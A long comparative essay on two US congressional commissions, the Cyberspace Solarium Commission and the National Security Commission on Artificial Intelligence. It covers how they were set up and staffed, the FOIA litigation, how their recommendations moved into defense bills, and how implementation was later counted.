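# The Cyberspace Solarium Commission and the National Security Commission on AI Compared

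## How Congress set up the two commissions and chose their members

The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence were temporary bodies that advised the United States government on technology and national security. Congress created both in a single law, which President Donald Trump signed on August 13, 2018. The Solarium Commission had to propose a strategy for defending the country in cyberspace, and the AI Commission had to advise on developing artificial intelligence for national security and defense. Both closed in late 2021. Because the same law created them and they worked in related fields, they allow a fairly clean comparison of two ways to set up such a commission.

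Both bodies are congressional commissions, a term with no formal definition. As a working definition, the Congressional Research Service's *Designing Congressional Commissions* (2018) defines one as an independent body of several members that Congress establishes for a limited time, that gives only nonbinding advice, that has some or all of its members appointed by legislators, and that reports to Congress. Congress and the executive have set up more than 200 commissions since 1983, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo based partly on interviews with Solarium commissioners and staff. The memo praises the Solarium Commission's design, but the foundation, a Washington think tank, is an interested party because it now houses the commission's successor project.

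Congress often creates commissions in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defense policy law. Most bills die, but the NDAA passes every year, so legislators add provisions to it that might never get a vote of their own. The act for fiscal year 2019 authorized a defense budget of $716 billion, according to *Important Cyber Provisions Now Law Under the 2019 NDAA* (Brown and Burd, 2018), written for the law firm Wiley Rein. The act also created these two commissions and at least one other, on military aviation accidents.

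Section 1652 of the act gave the Solarium Commission a question with candidate answers attached. It had to develop a consensus on how to defend the country against cyberattacks "of significant consequences", and to weigh the costs and benefits of several strategies. Brown and Burd list deterrence, international norms and "persistent engagement", which means continually disrupting an adversary's operations. The commissioners also had to judge existing policy and consider what new offices or powers the government needed. (The name recalls a 1953 exercise in which President Dwight Eisenhower had rival teams argue for different Soviet strategies.)

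Section 1051 gave the AI Commission a looser task than the Solarium Commission's, which was to choose a strategy. The AI Commission was to consider the "methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defense. The required topics included the risks of military AI and their bearing on international law, ethics, and standards for sharing training data, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Defense Authorization Act Creates New Commission* (2018).

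### The two statutes compared

| | Solarium Commission (section 1652) | AI Commission (section 1051) |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | No branch named | "In the executive branch" |
| Seats | 14 | 15 |
| Who filled them | Four seats belonged to named executive offices; party leaders in Congress filled ten | Chairs and ranking members of six committees filled 12, the Secretary of Defense two, the Secretary of Commerce one |
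| Seats reserved for legislators | Four | None |
| Leaders | Two co-chairs, both sitting legislators | A chair and a vice chair, both from outside Congress |
| Money authorized | $4 million | $10 million, as reported |
| Final report first due | September 1, 2019 | October 2020 |
| Final report published | March 11, 2020 | March 1, 2021 |
| Closed | December 21, 2021 | October 1, 2021 |

Sources disagree about the number of Solarium seats. A June 2018 speech in the Congressional Record (2018), given while the bill was still before the Senate, put the planned membership at 13. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Membership and Appointment Authority to Advisory Commissions, Boards, and Groups* (2019) lists 12 seats, with two for each of the four party leaders in Congress. That allocation cannot be right, because House Speaker Paul Ryan named three people on October 29, 2018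 (WisPolitics, *Speaker Ryan*, 2018). Federal Times' *The US cyberspace commission is taking shape … slowly* also lists three seats for the Senate majority leader. With two for each minority leader, the party leaders had ten seats to fill, the number Brown and Burd report.

Republicans controlled both chambers in 2018, so their leaders filled six of Congress's ten seats on the Solarium Commission and Democratic leaders filled four. Each leader had to pick one sitting member of his or her own chamber and choose the rest from outside it. For the AI Commission, Congress gave each party six picks. The chair and the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of six committees each made one pick. These were the Armed Services and Intelligence committees of both chambers, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Members of Trump's cabinet made the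 other three picks.

Edwards (2018), in *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission*, cites a report by the news site Sludge for the AI Commission's $10 million, which covered fiscal year 2019. The Solarium Commission could spend $4 million, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2020) adds that the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense had to supply staff and services free of charge. Because agencies paid part of the Solarium Commission's costs, the two budgets were closer than these figures suggest. The Solarium Commission could also subpoena witnesses.

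Neither commission kept to its timetable. The law allowed 45 days to form the Solarium Commission, until late September 2018, but Ryan's announcement came a month after that. The commission's report came out half a year after its original due date. Mark Montgomery, the executive director, later complained that many commissions "spend 12-18 months executing what should be the first two months". The AI Commission was given more time from the start. Slides among the papers of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020) show an interim report due in May 2019, annual reports due in August 2019 and August 2020, and a final report due in October 2020.

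Congress gave both bodies more time. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2020, it moved the AI Commission's final report to March 2021 and its closing date to October 2021. The Solarium Commission was originally due to end within 120 days of September 1, 2019. Section 1714 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 extended it by a year, to late December 2021. The commission listed this extension as number 0.0 among its own enacted recommendations. Government Technology's *Cyberspace Solarium Disbands, to Reform as Nonprofit* gives December 21 as the day the commission ended.

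### Who took the seats

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission had 14 members, all listed in the appendix of its *CSC Final Report* (2020). The co-chairs were Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican from Wisconsin. Senator Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, and Representative Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, held the other two congressional seats.

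Congress assigned the executive seats to four offices: the deputy secretaries of defense and homeland security, the principal deputy director of national intelligence, and the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). When the report appeared, only two of those offices had a regular holder, David Norquist at Defense and Christopher Wray at the FBI. The other two seats were held by David Pekoske, who ran the Transportation Security Administration and was also performing the duties of the deputy secretary of homeland security, and Andrew Hallman, who was performing the duties of the intelligence post.

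The six members from outside government knew it well. Chris Inglis had been deputy director of the National Security Agency, Suzanne Spaulding had been an under secretary of homeland security, and Patrick Murphy had been a congressman and acting secretary of the Army. Frank Cilluffo headed a cybersecurity institute at Auburn University, and Samantha Ravich headed a technology center at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Tom Fanning, chief executive of the electric utility Southern Company, was the only one running a large business.

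The AI Commission had far more members from business than the Solarium Commission. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. According to the commission's final roster, a Republican committee chairman nominated Schmidt and a Democratic ranking member nominated Work. Other members from business were Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon Web Services, Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google's cloud business. Members from research and public service included Steve Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Jason Matheny of Georgetown University, José-Marie Griffiths of Dakota State University and Mignon Clyburn, a former communications regulator. The roster includes no sitting legislator.

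The AI Commission's appointment rules, as summarized by the Congressional Research Service, neither reserved seats for legislators nor barred them from serving. In the same year, Congress did bar legislators from a study group on Syria. Placing the AI Commission "in the executive branch" may have ruled them out anyway, because the Constitution's Incompatibility Clause forbids members of Congress to hold an office under the United States at the same time. Whether a temporary advisory seat counts as such an office is open to argument, but a committee chair who appointed a colleague would have raised the question.

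### Did the executive members vote?

The four officials "actively participated in the Commission's deliberations", according to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's appendix, but abstained from approving the final report because of legal guidance from the executive branch. Formal approval therefore lay with the other ten members, the four legislators and six outsiders.

The appendix gives no reason for the guidance, but *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* (Trump, 2018) suggests a likely one. In it, the president objected to other sections of the act that would have made executive officials recommend legislation to Congress. The Constitution lets the president decide which measures to recommend. If the four senior officials had voted for a report full of draft bills, they would have come close to recommending those bills on the president's behalf. Abstaining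 kept the administration uncommitted and spared it from having to oppose proposals it disliked.

Having executive branch officials take part helped both sides, even though the officials did not vote. Spaulding told the Foundation for Defense of Democracies that commissions usually work in secret, then give the executive branch a finished report that agencies spend months reviewing, by which time "usually the administration is over". On the Solarium Commission, agencies saw the proposals while they could still change them. An adviser to the commission said officials took part because they knew that if they stayed away, Congress might make laws they did not like.

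### The executive branch, open records and open meetings

Placing the AI Commission in the executive branch had consequences its sponsors may not have intended. Trump raised the first on the day he signed the bill. Members of Congress were to choose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and Trump said the separation of powers prevented a body with that many legislative appointees from being part of the executive branch. His administration would therefore treat the commission as an independent entity outside that branch. He made no such objection to section 1652.

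The dispute mattered because of two openness laws. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets the public request records from executive agencies. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) requires many bodies that advise the executive branch to announce their meetings, hold them in public and publish their papers. Congress had not specified in section 1051 whether FACA applied, and the Congressional Research Service's 2019 list marks that entry "not specified".

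The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington group that campaigns and litigates over privacy and open government, sought the AI Commission's records and sued in September 2019, relying on both laws. The government argued that a purely advisory body is not an agency and so falls outside FOIA. Judge Trevor McFadden of the federal district court in Washington disagreed in December 2019, relying on the text of the statute that created the commission rather than the president's reading of it. That statute expressly placed the commission in the executive branch, and FOIA's definition of an agency includes establishments in that branch.

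The second ruling came on June 1, 2020. This time the government argued that if the AI Commission was an agency under FOIA, it could not also be an advisory committee under FACA. McFadden found that it could be both. From then on the AI Commission had to open its meetings and make its working papers available. It held its first public plenary meeting online in July 2020, after the commissioners had met in private for more than a year and delivered an interim report. EPIC had already been receiving records under FOIA before the ruling; the fourth batch, dated April 30, 2020, included the slides with the original deadlines.

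The Congressional Research Service records that FACA "does not apply" to the Solarium Commission, so it did not have to open its weekly meetings to the public. EPIC's winning argument about FOIA did not apply either, because Congress had not placed the commission in the executive branch. FOIA still covered papers that the FBI and the Pentagon kept about the commission's work, since both are agencies regardless of their leaders' roles on the commission.

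The lesson for future drafters is to state which branch of government a commission belongs to and whether FACA and FOIA apply to it. A sentence on each would have saved the AI Commission nine months of litigation. Deciding whether the two laws should apply is harder. Private meetings make it easier for a sitting senator or an FBI director to think aloud, but they leave the public with little beyond the members' own recollections of how a proposal came about. Most of what is known about the Solarium Commission's debates comes from people who were proud of them.

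### Commercial interests

The AI Commission's secrecy mattered more because several commissioners stood to gain, as they worked for companies that sold AI and computing services to the government. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle each had a senior executive on the commission, and all three were pursuing JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, around the time the commission was forming.

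Critics focused on Schmidt, who had a large fortune in Alphabet shares, invested widely in start-ups and chaired the body that would advise Washington on how much to spend on AI. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. The public had no easy way to see these investments at the time. Ethics specialists told CNBC this was a conflict of interest.

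CNBC also reported no indication that Schmidt had broken an ethics rule, and noted that Congress had designed the AI Commission as a panel of outsiders from the industry. That design is the main reply to the criticism, and it has some force. In 2018, few people understood large-scale machine learning without working for or investing in a company that sold it. The legislators who nominated Jassy and Schmidt knew how the two men made their money. The AI Commission's advice to raise federal spending on AI research would also have helped universities and government laboratories, and nobody has shown that any recommendation was included to benefit a particular commissioner.

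Still, the reply is a stronger defense against a charge of misconduct than against a complaint about how the panel was designed. People drawn from an industry tend to think it important, even if they are all scrupulous, and disclosure to an ethics official does not help readers judge how much to discount their advice. Congress could have asked for public lists of members' holdings or required a chair with no stake in the field.

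The Solarium Commission also had this problem. Fanning ran an electric utility while helping to write proposals on the security of critical infrastructure. Montgomery estimated that 30 percent of the recommendations came from meetings with industry and other outside groups, many of them arranged through private-sector commissioners. But Fanning was only one of 14 commissioners, and both co-chairs were elected officials.

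### Legislators or specialists

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Membership and Appointment Authority to Advisory Commissions, Boards, and Groups* (2024) gives the standard account of the trade-off in choosing commission members. A commission made up only of legislators gives Congress a lot of control but may differ little from an ordinary committee. Private citizens or executive appointees can bring broader expertise but reduce that control. A mixed commission might offer some control and some of the broader expertise.

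The Solarium Commission's veterans make a stronger claim for mixed membership. They say that legislators on a commission can carry its proposals into law themselves. One senior director told the Foundation for Defense of Democracies that having sitting subcommittee chairmen was "the big difference". Langevin chaired a House Armed Services subcommittee and King sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, so both worked on the NDAA each year. The veterans are insiders explaining their own success, and they concede that luck also helped. The parties had few fixed positions on cybersecurity in 2019, and the four legislators had reputations as moderates.

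Langevin's chairmanship was partly luck. The law required the House minority leader to appoint a representative but didn't mention committee posts, and Langevin took over the subcommittee only after Democrats won the House in November 2018. The previous chair was Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican whom the American Institute of Physics' news service, AIP, called the key lawmaker behind the AI Commission. Each commission therefore had an influential supporter on the same subcommittee, but Langevin was also a member of his. He had debated the Solarium Commission's proposals in its meetings and shared responsibility for the result.

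Appointing legislators as commissioners also has drawbacks. They are busy, and the design works only if they attend. King and Gallagher reportedly attended every meeting, which is a lot to expect of future co-chairs. Legislators may also steer a commission towards recommendations that Congress could pass. One Solarium director said that the staff wrote every recommendation "with political compromise in mind". On encryption, where law enforcement wants access to devices and security engineers oppose it, the co-chairs admitted that the best they could manage was a common statement of principles.

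A panel of specialists is freer to recommend what Congress does not yet want. It can also judge technical claims for itself, which mattered more in AI than in cybersecurity, where several of the Solarium Commission's outside members had already run government programs. The AI Commission's appointment rules let twelve senior legislators on six committees each choose a nominee. This gave it a wider base in Congress than the Solarium Commission's four seats for legislators could provide, although the twelve had no duty to read the AI Commission's drafts.

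## How each commission turned its advice into bill text

Both commissions drafted legislation to accompany their recommendations and intended it for the NDAA. They differed mostly in timing. The Solarium Commission published one report and then one volume of draft bills, while the AI Commission released advice in batches for a year before its final report. The fullest account of how the Solarium Commission worked is a 2025 memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which houses the successor project and interviewed the commission's staff. The commission's 2020 publications confirm the drafts and dates, but little is available to check the memo's account of the meetings.

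### How the Solarium Commission reached its recommendations

The commission divided its staff into three task forces and a fourth directorate. Task force staff had experience in military operations, homeland security or nonmilitary ways of shaping behavior in cyberspace. The fourth directorate handled topics that fit nowhere else, such as election security and quantum computing. Staff conducted more than 300 interviews and took part in more than 160 meetings and briefings with industry leaders.

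The commissioners met every week, and some flew in from other states. One task force leader said the staff were happy to be "so specific that people could disagree with us", but the commission wanted a unanimous report. Ravich recalled that when members could not agree, they weighed whether including a divisive proposal was worth the risk of outside critics exploiting the minority view.

The task forces brought their work together in a tabletop exercise modeled on Eisenhower's 1953 exercise, which led to NSC 162/2, the directive that set out his policy of nuclear deterrence. The commission's staff applied their proposed strategies to fictional cyber crises, and commissioners and other experts judged how well each one worked. This exposed gaps between the task forces' plans. Congress had asked the commission to weigh several strategies against each other, but the exercise led it to combine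 them into its central idea, "layered cyber deterrence", which calls for international norms, stronger defenses at home and consequences for attackers.

The March 2020 report made 82 recommendations for carrying out that strategy. The commission kept the report unclassified and fairly short, used few acronyms, and opened with a fictional account of a future disaster. Commissioners then hosted or joined more than 80 speaking events to promote it.

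### The 54 draft proposals

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission published its bill text in July 2020 in *Legislative Proposals* (2020), a volume of more than 250 pages containing 54 drafts. The foundation's memo describes these as 54 of the 82 recommendations, but going by the numbering, they cover 51. The numbers differ because the staff split four recommendations into two drafts each, merged two pairs into one draft each, and added a draft that extended the commission's own life. Some of the other recommendations called for action by the executive branch, state and local governments or private companies.

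In a preface, Montgomery described the drafts as the work of the staff alone. The staff had regularly consulted the commissioners, but the commissioners had neither edited nor approved the text. This left the legislators on the commission free to change the wording as they negotiated. It probably also suited the four executive officials, who had already abstained from approving the report.

The drafts were nearly ready for a member of Congress to introduce. For recommendation 1.2, which called for a cybersecurity committee in each chamber, the staff wrote two full resolutions. The Senate committee would have had exclusive jurisdiction over most cybersecurity matters and 15 members, eight chosen by the majority leader and seven by the minority leader. The staff exempted military and intelligence activities from its jurisdiction and gave the leaders of the Armed Services and Intelligence committees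 nonvoting seats, presumably to reduce resistance from those two powerful committees.

Congress created neither of the cybersecurity committees that the Solarium Commission proposed. Montgomery later said that more than 60 committees and subcommittees shared jurisdiction over cybersecurity, and that consolidating it was unrealistic unless a crisis exposed a failure of oversight. He thought King would call the failure to create the new committees the commission's basic failure. Providing bill text saves legislators work but does little to persuade those who would lose power if the bill passed.

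### Getting the drafts into the defense bill

The commission's best opportunity was the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. Congress was about to enact a defense authorization for the sixtieth year in a row, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Conference Report Summary for the Fiscal Year 2021 National Defense Authorization Act*. King and Langevin already worked on the bill each year, and Montgomery knew firsthand how it was put together because he had been policy director of the Senate Armed Services Committee under Chairman John McCain.

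Members of the Solarium Commission introduced dozens of amendments. The trade magazine FCW (2020) credited King with sponsoring or co-sponsoring 18 of them and Langevin with helping to submit at least 16. The commission published its volume of draft legislation in the same month that both chambers passed their bills, so the legislators presumably got much of their text from the commission's staff before publication. The pandemic had disrupted ordinary lobbying that year, and committee staff who needed material for the bill could use provisions that were already written.

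Langevin did much of the lobbying in Congress. Gallagher said in 2023 that Langevin would "harass me on the floor constantly" about a letter to sign or a colleague to approach. As part of this effort, the congressional commissioners wrote to the appropriators, the legislators who decide spending. The NDAA can authorize a program but does not fund it, so a recommendation that needed money also needed the appropriators' approval.

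Two hearings followed before negotiators settled the final bill. The House Armed Services Committee's *Review of the Recommendations of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission* (2021) records that the first took place in Langevin's subcommittee on July 30, 2020, so he chaired a hearing on a report he had helped write. A Senate Armed Services subcommittee held the second on August 4.

The final act included about two dozen of the commission's recommendations, but Congress weakened several of them. The staff had drafted provisions requiring defense contractors to join a threat intelligence program and allow searches for intruders on their networks. According to the list of enacted provisions that the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) published that December, the act instead ordered the Pentagon to study whether such programs were feasible. The commission also wanted an integrated cyber center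 inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, but got only a report on the idea. Congress did give CISA the power to issue subpoenas to identify vulnerable systems and warn their owners, much as the commission had proposed.

### The AI Commission's batches

The AI Commission (NSCAI) began releasing advice well before it finished its work. It published an initial report in July 2019 and an interim report that November, with 27 preliminary judgments. In March 2020 it decided to issue recommendations every quarter. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) explains that holding ideas back until the final report "will not serve the national interest". The technology was changing quickly, and Congress was then writing the defense and spending bills for fiscal year 2021.

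| Date | NDAA for fiscal year 2021 | Solarium Commission | AI Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Committees preparing their bills | Report with 82 recommendations | First batch, with draft bill text |
| July 1, 2020 | House committee considers amendments | | |
| July 21–23, 2020 | House and Senate pass their versions | 54 draft proposals, published in July | Second batch, 35 recommendations (July 22) |
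| October 2020 | Final text not yet agreed | | Third batch, 66 recommendations, with draft bill text |
| December 2020 | Negotiators release the final text | List of recommendations included | |
| January 1, 2021 | Becomes law | | |
| March 1, 2021 | | | Final report |

The AI Commission's first batch was a set of stand-alone memos, so that each committee could use the one on its subject. It included a funding table, because the commission wanted Congress to double federal spending on nondefense AI research to $2 billion. It also included 45 pages of draft legislation, written "primarily for the purposes of" the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Like the Solarium staff, the AI Commission's staff presented the text as their best effort and left the final wording to Congress. They drafted nothing for the chapter on cooperation with allies.

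NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included another 20 pages of draft text. Together, the two appendices are about a quarter as long as the Solarium volume. The final report also has its own appendix of draft legislation.

The AI Commission gathered evidence much as the Solarium Commission did. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Yll Bajraktari thanked government agencies for lending it staff and said it had consulted hundreds of people. The AI Commission worked more openly than the Solarium Commission, at least after it lost its court case. By the time of the final report, it had streamed five public meetings, about 15 hours in all, and posted more than 700 pages of draft material for comment, according to NSCAI's *Preface*.

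The practice of drafting bills may have started with the AI Commission, which published its first bill text four months before the Solarium volume appeared. The two staffs had neighboring offices, and in FDD's *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), the transcript of an event at the foundation, Gallagher told Schmidt that the Solarium Commission had been "smart enough to steal some of your ideas early on". Gallagher was being gracious to a fellow guest, so he may have exaggerated the debt, and one Solarium director told the foundation that thinking about legislation first set the Solarium Commission apart. At the event, Schmidt said that a friend with a doctorate on commissions had warned him that most of them write an admired report and then nothing happens. He credited Bajraktari with the idea of writing the legislation for Congress, and called it "pretty arrogant on our part".

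### Who carried the AI Commission's text

The AI Commission had no legislators among its members, so it needed someone else to offer its amendments. Two House members did so on July 1, 2020. Amendments released by the House Armed Services Committee (2020) include "NSCAI Recommendations for NDAA" from Langevin, who was also the Solarium Commission's busiest legislator, and another package of the AI Commission's recommendations from Stefanik.

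Langevin's amendment closely followed the commission's March draft. The staff had proposed training Pentagon recruiters and hiring managers in AI, with 20 percent completing the course in the first year and another 10 percent each year until the total reached 80 percent. Langevin kept all three figures. He also kept the proposal for a steering committee on emerging technology but changed who would lead it. The commission wanted it chaired jointly by the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the principal deputy director of national intelligence. Langevin replaced the last of these with the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, which kept the new body within the Pentagon, the department his congressional committee oversaw.

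The final act also adopted a version of the commission's advice on the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office then leading the Pentagon's work on AI. The commission wanted the center's director to report to the secretary of defense or, at the lowest, the deputy secretary, and Congress chose the deputy secretary.

The AI commission's final report, published in March 2021, was far longer than the Solarium Commission's, at 760 pages according to Schmidt. Its 16 main chapters give the principal recommendations, and separate "Blueprints for Action" explain which department should do what. The commission drafted executive orders as well as bills, since a president can carry out some of the advice without Congress.

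The AI commission then had about six months to advocate for its recommendations before closing in October. Bajraktari told Defense Daily that the commissioners would work to get specific proposals into the next NDAA. He distinguished "low-hanging fruit" from "big moves", which he hoped the White House and Congress would take on themselves.

### A cyber director and a technology council

Each commission thought the White House lacked a senior official or body in charge of its subject. In recommendation 1.3, the Solarium Commission proposed a National Cyber Director, who would work in the Executive Office of the President, need Senate confirmation, and serve as the president's main adviser on cybersecurity. King liked to say that the post would give legislators "one throat to choke", and he told Langevin's subcommittee that the government had capable people but "no central point of oversight".

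The House included the national cyber director position in its version of the NDAA, and the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on a separate bill to create it. The Senate's version only ordered an independent assessment of the idea. The White House threatened to veto the NDAA and objected to several of its cyber provisions, but negotiators kept the position in the final text as section 1752. The co-chairs thanked Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the Armed Services Committee, for getting it included. Trump vetoed the act, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021. Inglis, one of the Solarium commissioners, became the first director.

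In October 2020, the AI Commission's leaders instead called for a "White House-led technology council" and a technology adviser who would write a national strategy for competing in technology. The final report proposed the council as the Technology Competitiveness Council, to be led by the vice president. It was not created in the years that followed. In June 2023, Schmidt recalled that the commission had proposed oversight at the vice president's level and said, "That is not yet a solved problem."

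Timing explains only part of the difference. The Solarium Commission had its proposal ready in March 2020, while the AI Commission called for its council in October, after both chambers had passed their bills. Negotiators usually resist adding proposals that neither chamber has passed. But the AI Commission could have tried again with the next NDAA.

The council also depended more on the president. Congress can create an office, fund it and question its head, but it cannot ensure that a vice president holds useful meetings. Supporters of the cyber director had other advantages. The chairwoman of the Oversight Committee said both parties already agreed on the need for one, and four of the commissioners who had proposed it were in Congress during the negotiations. Having legislators on the commission probably helped, but one comparison is not enough to tell how much.

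### The AI research resource

The AI Commission did better with a more modest proposal. In its first batch of recommendations, it proposed a National AI Research Resource, a cloud system that would give researchers and students computing power, government data sets and technical help. University researchers often cannot afford the computing power and data that large technology companies have.

The National Security Commission on AI asked Congress to create the National AI Research Resource in stages. Its draft bill, the first in the appendix, would have set up a task force under the heads of the National Science Foundation and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The task force would have had 180 days to decide who should own and run the resource, and a five-year pilot would have followed. The commission suggested $25 million for the first year.

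Congress included a task force in the FY2021 NDAA. The task force published its plan in January 2023, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot a year later. The proposal had the advantage of being early and inexpensive, and it gave the work to existing agencies. It also began with a study, and Congress turned several bolder Solarium proposals into studies.

### Batches or a single package

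The main argument for releasing proposals in batches is speed. The AI Commission's March 2020 text had reached a House committee by July 1, eight months before the final report. If the commission had waited for that report, it would have missed the FY2021 NDAA. Early release also let the commission test ideas on the people who would have to carry them out, and it reserved the right to change its mind before the final report.

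But quarterly batches do not fit an annual bill well. The second batch came out on July 22, 2020, a day after the House passed its NDAA and a day before the Senate passed its own. Among its 35 recommendations was a classified technology annex to the National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main planning document. A Democratic committee staffer told Defense Daily that the annex was missing from the bill because it belonged to a set that "came out too late to be included". The third batch came later still, so only the first of the three 2020 batches was well timed for that year's bill.

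Publishing a single package also let the Solarium Commission present its proposals as parts of one strategy, each with a number that committee staff could use to find the matching draft. Its members could trade one proposal against another before approving the whole, which is harder when a commission has already published a third of its advice. The risk is that one delay holds up every proposal. The Solarium report was six months late, and with a few more months' delay it would have missed the FY2021 bill.

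A commission with sitting legislators can take that risk more easily, because those members can offer amendments before the staff publishes its drafts and are still in Congress the following year. King said in the summer of 2020 that any proposals left out of that year's defense bill would return as separate legislation or in the next year's bill. The AI Commission could keep pressing for its proposals only until October 2021, so it had more reason to release its advice early. It would have done better to set its deadlines around the committees' schedule instead of setting them quarterly.

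## How much of the advice was adopted, and how to count it

According to one assessment, the US government had fully implemented 35 percent of the Solarium Commission's original recommendations by October 2025. Including partial implementation raises the figure to almost 70 percent, and adding proposals that were still making progress raises it to almost 87 percent. Nobody appears to have published a similar assessment of the AI Commission's advice, so the two commissions' success rates can't be compared.

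### What a count has to settle

The commission's proposal for "continuity of the economy" planning counts as adopted under some definitions but not others. Recommendation 3.2 asked for a plan to restart the economy after a major disruption, and Congress ordered one in section 9603 of the FY2021 NDAA. The Biden administration sent Congress its response in August 2023 but dismissed the need for further planning. The commission's veterans still didn't have the plan they wanted, so *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024) listed the proposal among ten priorities for the next administration.

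Counting provisions gives a different result from counting recommendations. Four items in the FY2021 NDAA addressed recommendation 1.4, on strengthening CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, while section 1706 addressed two recommendations. The share adopted also depends on which recommendations are included in the total. The March 2020 report had 82, and the commission added 34 more in later white papers on subjects such as the pandemic, the federal cyber workforce and disinformation, for a total of 116.

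The people who count the adopted recommendations also have a stake in the result. CSC 2.0, the commission's successor project at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, publishes the annual assessments. Montgomery leads the project, and former commissioners advise it. The project continues a review that Congress assigned to the commission in the FY2021 NDAA.

Ma and Montgomery (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, sort the recommendations into five categories:

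- **Implemented:** Congress has passed legislation that includes the recommendation, the president has issued an executive order, or someone has taken "other definitive action".
- **Nearing or partial implementation:** the recommendation is in a bill or order with a clear path to approval, or existing law or policy covers part of it.
- **On track:** Congress or the executive branch is considering it, or there are measurable signs of progress.
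- **Progress limited or delayed:** nobody has rejected it, but no bill includes it and no known policy work is under way.
- **Significant barriers:** the authors do not expect it to move soon, though a future crisis could revive it.

The second category is awkward because it groups proposals that Congress is about to pass in full with ones that the government has half carried out and may never finish. Assessors also have to use judgment. Laura Bate, a senior director who helped write the first assessment, said at a webinar on the day it came out that the ratings drew on legislation, appropriations, executive orders and public statements, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. She said a report of delays should serve as "a signal flare and not a write-off", so the ratings were partly a way to ask for help.

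### The figures from 2021 to 2025

The table gives the number of recommendations in each category and the percentage fully implemented. CSC 2.0 published percentages for most years, which convert exactly to whole numbers of recommendations.

| Assessment | Total | Implemented | Nearing or partial | On track | Limited | Barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 82 | 18 (22.0%) | 11 | 36 | 13 | 4 |
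| September 2022 | 82 | 25 (30.5%) | 23 | 22 | 10 | 2 |
| September 2023 | 82 | 33 (40.2%) | 23 | 18 | 7 | 1 |
| September 2023 | 116 | 42 (36.2%) | 36 | 26 | 11 | 1 |
| September 2024 | 82 | 39 (47.6%) | 26 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| October 2025 | 82 | 29 (35.4%) | 28 | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| October 2025 | 116 | 42 (36.2%) | 37 | 18 | 13 | 6 |

The assessment that gave the first figure, 22 percent, came out on August 12, 2021, 17 months after the March 2020 report. The foundation's 2025 memo on the commission wrongly dates the figure to less than a year after the report.

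The two rows for 2023 use different denominators. *CSC 2.0 Report* (Edwards, 2023) gave a figure of 36.2 percent for all 116 recommendations. Placing that figure between the 2022 and 2024 figures for the original 82 would understate the progress made in 2023 and overstate the progress made in 2024.

The larger list also masks part of the later decline. Its total of fully implemented recommendations was 42 in both 2023 and 2025, but the number from the original recommendations fell from 33 to 29, while the number from the 34 later ones rose from nine to 13.

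### Why the rate fell in 2025

Between the 2024 and 2025 assessments, the number of original recommendations rated as fully implemented fell from 39 to 29. Ma and Montgomery described the loss as "nearly a quarter," although ten out of 39 is slightly more than that. All the lower categories grew, but CyberScoop's *US 'slipping' on cybersecurity, annual Cyberspace Solarium Commission report concludes* reported that the percentages had dropped in every category, which is impossible when they add up to 100.

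Ma and Montgomery attribute the reversal mainly to budget cuts, staff losses and vacant leadership posts under the second Trump administration. Their clearest example is the State Department's cyber bureau, which opened in April 2022. Congress wrote it into law in the NDAA for fiscal year 2023. By the time of the report, the administration had cut the bureau's funding and staff and had not nominated a successor to its first ambassador, who left in January 2025. Ma and Montgomery therefore moved the recommendation from full to partial implementation.

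But Congress had not repealed the law that established the bureau, and under the written definition a law was enough for a recommendation to count as implemented. The assessors had started to consider whether the resulting institution could still do its job, which is more useful to know but is a different test. A simple count of enacted recommendations would have fallen less, and perhaps not at all.

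Some losses would count under any definition. In August 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced that she was closing the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which the Solarium Commission had wanted Congress to strengthen and write into law. The Federal Communications Commission had launched a security label for smart devices in January, but its chairman paused the program in June to investigate the company administering it.

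CSC 2.0 had reasons to emphasize the decline, since it used the same report to ask Congress and the president to restore money and staff to CISA and the State Department, though in earlier years it had reasons to emphasize success. The report explains what happened to each recommendation, so a skeptical reader can dispute individual ratings. A project concerned only with the commission's reputation would also be unlikely to have announced a 12-point drop.

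No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026, although the previous five all came out between August and October. The project still exists; Montgomery's author note on *Government tech debt is a national security risk* (2026), a commentary published on November 18, describes him as its executive director. The October 2025 figures are therefore the latest available, and they predate more than a year of policy changes.

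### The claim that three-quarters were implemented

On October 9, 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies wrote in its memo that "three-quarters of CSC recommendations have been implemented". Thirteen days later, it published the assessment that put the figure at 35 percent.

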